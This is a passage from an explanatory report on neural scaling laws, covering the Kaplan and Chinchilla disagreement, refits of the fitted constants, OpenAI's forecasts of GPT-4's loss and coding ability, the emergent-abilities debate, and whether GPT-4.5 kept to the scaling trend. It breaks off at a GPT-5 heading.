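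Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on a large model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent, and did better in 51 of the subjects. Its loss on a set of Wikipedia articles was about 4 per cent lower, though its larger training set was more likely to include some of the test text.

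This was a forecast about models larger than any in the fit, and it was correct. However, it was tested on only one pair of large runs, and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. In smaller trials that change alone lowered the loss, so the better division of compute can't account for the whole gain.

### Why the two laws disagreed

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's recipe made the network about 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann's made each about 3.2 times larger. The difference compounds, and by Gopher's compute budget, a network sized by Hoffmann's methods would be at least four times smaller than Gopher.

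Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and much of the final improvement depends on that. Kaplan's team planned every run for the same length, about 130 billion tokens, and used the losses along the way to represent shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than a run planned to stop there would have reached. This error was greatest for the shortest runs. It made large networks trained briefly look worse than they were at small compute budgets and had less effect at larger ones, so the best network size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan's team extrapolated from the early part of training instead of from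 finished runs.

The range of network sizes mattered too. Many of Kaplan's networks had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. The best loss at each compute budget follows a slightly curved path on logarithmic axes, so a straight line fitted to small models has a different slope from one fitted to larger models. Kaplan's team also left embeddings out of their parameter counts, though these make up much of a small network and very little of a large one. This would also make the best network size appear to grow faster with compute.

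Developers wasted compute by acting on this mistake. GPT-3, Gopher and Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whereas Hoffmann's main estimate of the optimal number for a network of GPT-3's size is 3.7 trillion. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that switching to Hoffmann's division of compute between parameters and data reduces loss as much as multiplying compute by 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and by four at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

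Kaplan's straight line fit its data well. Between 5 × 10¹⁹ and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is within the range Kaplan's team measured, Hoffmann's formula gives an 11 per cent fall in total loss, the same as Kaplan's figure. For a tenfold increase from Gopher's budget, Hoffmann's formula gives a fall of 3.5 per cent. A curve approaching a floor can look straight for several orders of magnitude. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys fits of this kind and finds that nearly all those without a floor give an exponent of about 0.05. Because these fits all leave out the floor, their agreement is not evidence that it is absent.

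A clean trend line can therefore mislead in both directions. Kaplan's line has no floor on prediction error, so it overstates the gains from very large increases in compute. It also describes training runs that divided compute poorly between model size and data, so it understates what the same compute could have achieved at GPT-3's scale.

### How much the constants can be trusted

Hoffmann's team estimated the best division of compute in three ways. Two methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, which was also about the ratio used for Chinchilla itself, but the parametric formula implied about 70. To find out why, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour.

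They found two faults in the published fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 overstates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the DeepMind researchers had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best constants. One of the researchers later confirmed this. The same fault made the published confidence interval for the exponent a, 0.454 to 0.455, far too narrow. An interval that narrow would have needed some 600,000 training runs. The refitted value is 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods.

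*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that others have reproduced the rule that networks and data should grow together, and that the rule holds up under sizeable changes to the data used to fit it. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less universal. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues that this ratio is lower for better text.

The constants matter more the further one extrapolates. For a network of 10 trillion parameters, the three original methods gave optimal training sets of 216, 292 and 1,426 trillion tokens. The loss floor, E, is also uncertain. Refitting raised it by 0.12, more than half the reducible loss that the original constants gave for Chinchilla. At 1,000 times Gopher's compute budget, the original constants give a loss of 1.77 and the refitted ones give 1.86. The original prediction is below the refitted floor, so if the refit is right, no model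 could reach it.

### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI put a fitted law to a harder test with GPT-4. A run of that size was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company built training methods that behave in the same way at every scale and used small runs to forecast the large one. It fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and a and b set the size of the rest and how fast it falls (b is negative). OpenAI has not published the three values. The runs behind the fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and measured the loss on its own internal computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

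The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the fit predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but gives no figure for the error. On the published graph, GPT-4's point lies on the dotted line that OpenAI drew through the smaller models. The graph spans about ten orders of magnitude of compute, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. The smaller models therefore covered about six of these, and the forecast extended across the other four. If GPT-4 (2023) took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest run used to forecast its loss took no more than 2 × 10²¹, which is not much above the estimate for GPT-2 (2019).

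This is the strongest evidence in the period for extrapolation, the third step of the argument. The forecast came before the result and extended far beyond the data. Most scaling curves are fitted to models that already exist, and a flexible enough formula will fit almost any of them. OpenAI also used the same training method for the small runs and the large one, so better techniques can't explain the match.

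The GPT-4 forecast is still a single case, and OpenAI could choose whether to publish it. The missing error figure matters because, close to the floor, a small error in total loss can mean a much larger error in the reducible part. On Hoffmann's original constants, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided well between model size and data, would have a loss of about 1.82, of which 0.13 is reducible. A 10 per cent error in the reducible part would put the total off by less than 1 per cent. Code has a different floor from ordinary text, so these numbers don't apply directly to GPT-4, but the same problem arises.

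The forecast supports extrapolation up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the method stays fixed and there is enough suitable data. The largest run on Epoch AI's list used about 25 times as much compute, and the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 are better evidence for these larger scales. The forecast is weaker evidence further out, partly because inputs that were plentiful for GPT-4 may not remain so.

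### When text runs short

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data." Hoffmann and colleagues found that text matters as much as network size, and text is harder to obtain. If data has to grow as the square root of compute, every hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' main projection, a network of 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one of 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 42 trillion tokens, about 30 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

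Suppose the world had only 1.4 trillion tokens of text and a model gained nothing from training on them twice. The formula's data term would stay at 0.14, and even an infinitely large network could only lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.92 to 1.84. A shortage of data would thus set a second floor on the loss, above the irreducible one. The two floors would be hard to tell apart on a graph because extra compute stops helping at either, but more text would lower only the one caused by the data shortage.

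A real shortage would be less abrupt, because developers can repeat text. DeepMind already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times when training Chinchilla, though it didn't finish most of its sources even once. The standard formulas don't cover heavy repetition. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling on web text and computer code, but limited the claim to training that uses the data no more than once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out more generally that researchers calibrated today's laws for plentiful data read once. Applying them when data is scarce means extrapolating to new conditions as well as to a larger scale.

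Companies train their models on more text per parameter than Hoffmann's rule requires. The rule's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller network is cheaper to run for customers. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. Training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's total, although the network is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size.

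The formula is also less reliable for models like this. It adds the shortfalls from size and data as though neither affected the other, and *scaling laws*, a researcher's blog post, argues that this assumption begins to fail when training continues far past the compute-optimal point. Which network has the lower predicted loss also depends on the constants used. For networks with these sizes and token counts, the original constants give the small one a lower loss than GPT-3 (1.94 against 1.98), while the re-estimated constants give it a slightly higher loss (2.02 against 2.01).

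### Why loss follows a power law

Statistical theory explains the general shape of the curve but predicts a faster fall than has been measured. Hoffmann and colleagues derive three terms for the loss: the error of an ideal predictor, the extra error of the best network of a given size, and the further error from taking only a limited number of training steps. Known results for simpler cases suggest that the second and third terms should each shrink with an exponent of about 0.5, in which case ten times the compute would remove 44 per cent of the reducible loss. The measured exponents are lower, so it removes only 30 to 34 per cent.

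Other explanations start from the structure of text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a larger network to a telescope with a wider aperture, and more data to a longer exposure. Either reveals finer detail, which in text means weaker and rarer correlations. A toy calculation shows how this can produce a power law. Suppose text contains many patterns, a model learns the most common ones first, and the share of the loss due to the kth pattern is proportional to 1/k^1.34. After the model has learned K patterns, the loss due to the rest is proportional to 1/K^0.34. Each tenfold increase in K cuts this loss by 54 per cent, as long as the remaining patterns follow the same formula.

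This explanation makes smooth scaling unsurprising, but it does not imply that the trend will continue indefinitely. If it is right, the trend ends where the list of patterns in human writing changes form. Small models offer little evidence about where that happens, because they have not learned the patterns that would settle the question.

*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* tries to explain the values of the exponents as well. It attributes the loss to imperfect representation (a network of limited size has to store many concepts), imperfect transformation (it must also compute how they combine) and incomplete training. Kaplan's team had suggested more loosely that an exponent may be roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data.

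None of these explanations gives a level of compute at which the power law should stop. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) observes that theories of its time explained the power law but not the levelling-off at low error. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without a theory it was hard to know when their laws could be trusted. Their crossing point was a serious attempt to find where the power law would end, but GPT-4 went past it. E is a different kind of limit, which a model can approach but never reach.

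A model whose loss is near the floor may still have much to gain. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every passage, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any of them less able. The distance from the floor is therefore a better measure than the loss itself, and a small reduction in that distance could accompany a large improvement in what a model can do. Whether it does has to be checked task by task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that while average loss falls smoothly with scale, performance improves on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few.

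## GPT-3 and GPT-4: which abilities could be forecast from scale

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, but nobody could tell from that forecast which tasks GPT-4 would be able to do. The loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses these digits at random has a loss of 2.3 on each, and a model that has mastered addition has a loss of zero. Learning to add would lower the average loss by only 0.000023, too little to see on a scaling curve.

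Forecasting an ability therefore requires a second relation, between loss or compute and scores on a test of that ability. Researchers began looking for one when GPT-3 came out and found that scores averaged over many tests followed a much more regular trend than scores on single tests.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether a large enough model could do without this extra training. Each prompt described a task and included no worked examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The model's parameters stayed fixed, so anything it learned about the task during the test came from the prompt. Learning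 from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning.

The researchers ran the tests on eight models of similar design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so larger models also made better use of the examples in the prompt. In one task, the researchers inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered about 67 per cent of the words with 100 examples and 8 per cent with none. Such text was probably uncommon in the training data, which suggests that GPT-3 learned the task from the prompt.

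The eight models differed mainly in size, so comparing them gives better evidence that scale causes gains in ability than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. Average performance improved smoothly, but results on individual tasks were very uneven. The 13-billion-parameter model, the second largest, solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-3, with about 13 times the training compute, scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition, 80 per cent on three-digit addition and 94 per cent on three-digit subtraction. It solved about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones.

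Memorisation does not seem to explain GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which would be less likely if it were reproducing memorised answers.

On other tasks, greater scale helped little or not at all. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 still did poorly on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Someone who had seen only the seven smaller models' results could have predicted GPT-3's average score fairly well, but would have had little reason to expect it to add three-digit numbers.

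### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases like the arithmetic one. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against compute, the line stays near random guessing and then rises steeply. On MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

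The threshold depends on the model as well as the task. Scores on a set of arithmetic problems rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and 10²³ for LaMDA, a Google model. Wei and colleagues expect better data to lower such thresholds, and they do not claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts, as they did on a test called Word in Context. The model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was at fault and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But more scale was enough for Google's PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3 and later scored well above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

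In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abrupt jumps come from the choice of metric. Many tests give credit only for entirely correct answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, each token is independently right or wrong, and accuracy per token rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. The chance of a perfect answer is then the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

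| Compute | Accuracy per token | Perfect ten-token answers | Negative logarithm of the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% | 1.1 |

On a test of 100 questions, the first three models would get about zero, one and three right. The next two would get 11 and 35, and a model with 95 per cent accuracy per token would get 60. A graph of these scores would show a sudden new ability, even though the models had improved at the same rate throughout. A graph of the accuracy per token, or of the logarithm in the last column, would show the improvement from the start.

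Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They found that on six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell with scale even among small models whose scores were still close to random. The strongest version of the claim, that nothing in small models hints at later abilities, is therefore wrong for those tasks. But Wei and colleagues could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply.

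The metric doesn't account for everything either. If errors in the three digits of a sum are independent, GPT-3's rise from under 10 to 80 per cent implies that accuracy per digit rose from under 46 to 93 per cent, which is still a large gain for 13 times the compute. Wei and colleagues also point to classification tasks such as Word in Context, where the answer is a single choice, so errors can't accumulate over a long string of tokens. A later review of the evidence, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), concludes that changing the metric sometimes removes the jump and sometimes doesn't.

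Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, attribute the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.25 to 0.35, which lowers its loss on that answer. If the probability of one wrong option rises from 0.20 to 0.40 at the same time, the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how probability shifts among all the options, which can't be determined from the loss on the correct one.

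Even where the metric fully explains a jump, the jump can matter in practice. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a bank can't use a sum with only most of its digits right. Schaeffer's 2023 argument is therefore mostly about prediction. It gives forecasters a reason to look for finer measurements, but what people can do with the model can still change abruptly.

### Forecasting GPT-4's ability to write code

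OpenAI used a finer measurement of this kind for GPT-4. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which the model writes a short function in the Python language. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where C is training compute, the average runs over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left-hand side is the same kind of quantity as the last column of the table above. It is zero when every attempt succeeds and grows without limit as the pass rate approaches zero.

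Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model passes each problem in a group 10 per cent of the time, which makes the left-hand side 2.3, and that the value of k means each hundredfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. Three such increases then raise the pass rate from 10 per cent to 32, 56 and 75 per cent. The pass rate rises by a different amount each time, but it follows from a power law with just two constants, which a developer can estimate from small runs.

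OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI plotted. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

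This is a real forecast of a useful ability across three orders of magnitude, but only for problems that small models could already solve occasionally. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it could not estimate lower pass rates. The method predicts how quickly occasional success becomes reliable, so it can't be used on problems that the smaller models have never solved.

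With more attempts per problem, an evaluator can see that first success in a smaller model. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports pass rates on single HumanEval problems for six small models. On one hard problem, the three smallest models, with up to 0.2 billion parameters, never succeeded. The model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded at a rate of 1 in 1,600 attempts, and the one with 1.5 billion at 13 in 1,600. An evaluator who gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model only 20 attempts would see no success about 85 per cent of the time, and so would miss the 13-fold improvement. Averaging over problems also hides this improvement, because the pass rate on an easy problem rose from 0.4 to 80 per cent across the six models and would dominate the average.

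### A trend that reversed

OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have given a wrong forecast. Some tasks show inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, this can happen when a wrong answer is a more probable continuation of the text than the right one, so models that predict text better choose it more consistently.

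In one such task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must say whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone pays $10 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $500 and loses. The correct answer is yes, because the bet was worth $50 on average. But in all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. The examples are labelled correctly, but the labels fit judging by the outcome as well as they fit judging by the odds. A model that learns to judge by the outcome will answer no.

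Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so the decline over several model sizes was poor evidence of how the next model would perform. A plausible explanation is that intermediate models were capable enough to pick up the misleading pattern and GPT-4 was capable enough to disregard it. OpenAI's result doesn't establish this, and GPT-4 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so scale may not be the only cause.

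### Extrapolating benchmark scores

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was an early attempt to forecast scores across many tests at once. It extended the benchmark curves of GPT-3 and its smaller versions. GPT-4's results are broadly consistent with those curves continuing to rise. GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, compared with 85.5 for GPT-3.5. It scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, compared with 81.6 for GPT-3.5.

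These scores only weakly test such an extrapolation. A forecaster has to use outside estimates of GPT-4's compute to choose which point on the curve to compare it with. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3 in data and training method. A forecast based on scale could therefore have overestimated the effect of scale and still predicted the right score, because better methods made up the difference.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied far more models. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and evaluated roughly 2,000 more models themselves. Developers had trained most of these models further after pretraining to follow instructions or solve problems. The researchers asked what score the best models reach for a given amount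 of pretraining compute.

They defined "the best" as the 98th percentile instead of the maximum, so that one odd result could not move the curve. One model built on Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 83 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36. Its name includes the word "Benchmaxx", so it may have been tuned to score well on benchmarks, though the researchers did not try to establish the cause.

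The boundary they fitted is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-ten logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve, L is the height of the rise, a sets where the rise happens, and β sets how steep it is. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute, the fitted boundary is 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests instruction following; 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

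To test the curve, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to the models in each period and checked it against those in the next. If the fit is right, 98 per cent of the later models should score below the curve. The actual share differed from 98 per cent by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. These errors are in the share of models, not in test scores, so an error of 2.2 points could mean that about 4 per cent of new models score above the curve instead of 2 per cent.

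Knowing the compute therefore helped, but forecasts that ignored it were not terrible. The check also covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so it tested whether the relation between compute and scores would still hold a few months later, not whether it would hold for larger models. In a further test on models released up to March 2026, the boundary remained a good upper limit for most tasks.

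The main exception was mathematics. On the hard MATH problems, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15 to 52 per cent. Developers may have trained the later models on more text, and so with more compute, but a change this large in models of one size must owe a lot to better methods. A forecast of mathematical ability based on size alone would have been badly wrong within a few years.

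### Why single tests are hard to predict

To measure how often the simplest kind of forecast works, Lourie and colleagues reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to fit, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the experiment also changed the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used more answer choices. Which of two training datasets looked better on a reading test depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code.

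Some of this unpredictability comes from how people measure abilities. One study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a study with a wider range did find one. Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques might remove many of the irregularities. Their 39 per cent is therefore a fair measure of what forecasters could do with 2025 methods, but it may underestimate how much is predictable in principle.

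Hu and colleagues, including all three researchers from that study, have since improved on the standard method. They trained a small neural network to forecast the scores of language models during training. Its input is the model's accuracy over the first 20 per cent of a training run, together with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and it predicts accuracy over the remaining 80 per cent. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that relate average loss to accuracy, even though the researchers had given the curves the true future loss.

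Part of the network's advantage comes from using more than the average loss. Two models can have the same average loss but different patterns of errors, and a version of the network that was given only averages did worse. The network was trained on models with a billion parameters or fewer, but it also held up better than the logistic curves on unfamiliar models with up to 12 billion. The curves' errors on those models were about four times as large as on familiar ones.

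The forecasts are still short-range, since going from 20 to 100 per cent of a run is a fivefold increase in compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. They also remain much more accurate for some tests than for others. The average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ, where guessing the average score from the training data would have given an error of 7.

### Averages and new abilities

The average score across many tasks can be predictable even when the scores on individual tasks are not. Suppose 40 tasks each go from complete failure to complete success at some threshold of compute, and the thresholds are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude. The average score then rises almost steadily, by 25 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster could predict the next 25-point rise with some confidence without knowing which ten tasks will produce it.

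Real scores also rise and fall together to some extent. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their six benchmarks to a few underlying factors, only the first of the top three clearly rose with compute. This is a reason to trust forecasts of a model's overall ability more than forecasts of its particular strengths. Such forecasts work best when the tests already exist, smaller models score above zero and below the maximum, and training methods change little. Scores on several tests in the older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard lost most of their connection with compute once the best models stopped improving on them.

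Scale is much less useful for forecasting an ability that nobody is testing for. Forecasters have no earlier results to extrapolate from, and as Wei and colleagues note, nobody knows the full range of tasks that language models can do from a prompt. Some abilities also depend on techniques that people invent later. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, helped LaMDA with mathematical word problems only at around 10²³ FLOP and above. A researcher who tried the technique only on smaller models would have found it useless or harmful, and testing the larger model only on direct answers would not have shown that it could do better.

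## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a larger model that disappointed and a successor trained with less compute

After OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 came true, many people expected a much larger and far more capable GPT-5 within a couple of years. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects the main reports from late 2024 that new models were late or disappointing. Bloomberg wrote that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was behind schedule. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

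SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, disputed this. It reported that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved as much as its scale implied, and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could transfer most of the larger model's ability to the smaller one, it had little reason to sell the larger one. Understanding AI replied that both accounts could be true. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for access to its best model, which suggests that customers would have paid a high price for a much better large model.

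### What GPT-4.5 added

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without publishing its size or training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, training took between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 to 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The usual figure of ten times falls within this range. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power for the run, so the company had to train across several.

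GPT-4.5 answers directly, unlike a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's previous general model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
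| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all five tests, and by a wide margin in science, mathematics and factual recall. It made up answers to 37 per cent of the questions on SimpleQA, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini was much cheaper than GPT-4.5 and far better at mathematics and fixing software.

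The difference was smaller when people compared the two general models side by side. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answer to GPT-4o's 57 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of request. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o in Lockwood's comparison, and said the new model was not a replacement for GPT-4o. In the system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" and placed it below OpenAI's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. METR put its time horizon at about 30 minutes, meaning that it completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long.

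### Did the scaling law hold?

In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says that GPT-4.5 performed as the company had projected for the next order of magnitude of compute. He explains that OpenAI projects each model's performance from all the models it trained before.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's models shows how users could be disappointed even if such a projection were right. With the original constants, GPT-3 has a loss of 1.98, and a run that divides GPT-4's compute well between model size and training text has a loss of 1.82. Ten times as much compute lowers this to 1.78. The reducible part of the loss falls by 30 per cent, as the law predicts, but the total falls by only a quarter as much as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That earlier drop was larger partly because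 GPT-4 used about 63 times GPT-3's compute, rather than ten times, and partly because GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size, so OpenAI could gain by correcting that as well as by using more compute.

Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported on launch day that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns. Under a power law, returns diminish from the start, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of a shrinking amount of error. A small gain from a very expensive run is therefore evidence that the law has failed only if the gain is smaller than the law predicts.

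The blogger tmychow tried to check this from outside the company in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters within eight months, so they should differ greatly in compute but little in method. The post fits a relation between pretraining compute and benchmark scores to these models and extends it to GPT-4.5, which it assumes had ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5's scores are on or above the resulting line.

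This evidence is useful, but it depends on a comparison between two companies. OpenAI may have used better data or better training after pretraining, which would raise GPT-4.5 above Meta's line even if the extra compute had helped less than it should have. One reader of the post noted that later training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the tests. Without the untuned base models, nobody outside OpenAI can separate these effects.

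It is also unclear how large a step GPT-4.5 was. OpenAI wrote that the model improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency "by more than 10x". If OpenAI also used ten times as many operations, effective compute rose 100-fold, the usual distance between whole-numbered GPT models, and the gains look poor for a step of that size. If the tenfold figure already combines hardware and efficiency, the gains look normal. Chen's description mentions both more computing power and efficiency gains, so it fits either reading. The post on Llama 3 reports similar results when it allows for methods becoming four times as efficient each year, which somewhat supports the view that the trend held.

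Chen's claim is weaker evidence than the GPT-4 forecast, because OpenAI published neither the projection nor its error. OpenAI may also have chosen the name after seeing the result. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, and Lee (2025) makes the same point in the title *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*. The model could therefore have matched expectations for a GPT-4.5 and still fallen well short of what its developers originally hoped for.

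Even if the scaling law held exactly, users had reasons not to notice. In the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, they had moved to GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. They compared GPT-4.5 with the best of these, some of which already had better training methods. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o was trained with 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the same as GPT-4, so most of GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4 probably came from better methods. Users therefore judged the tenfold increase in compute by what it added to improvements they already had at a fraction of the price.

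### GPT-5 and the case that scaling had ended

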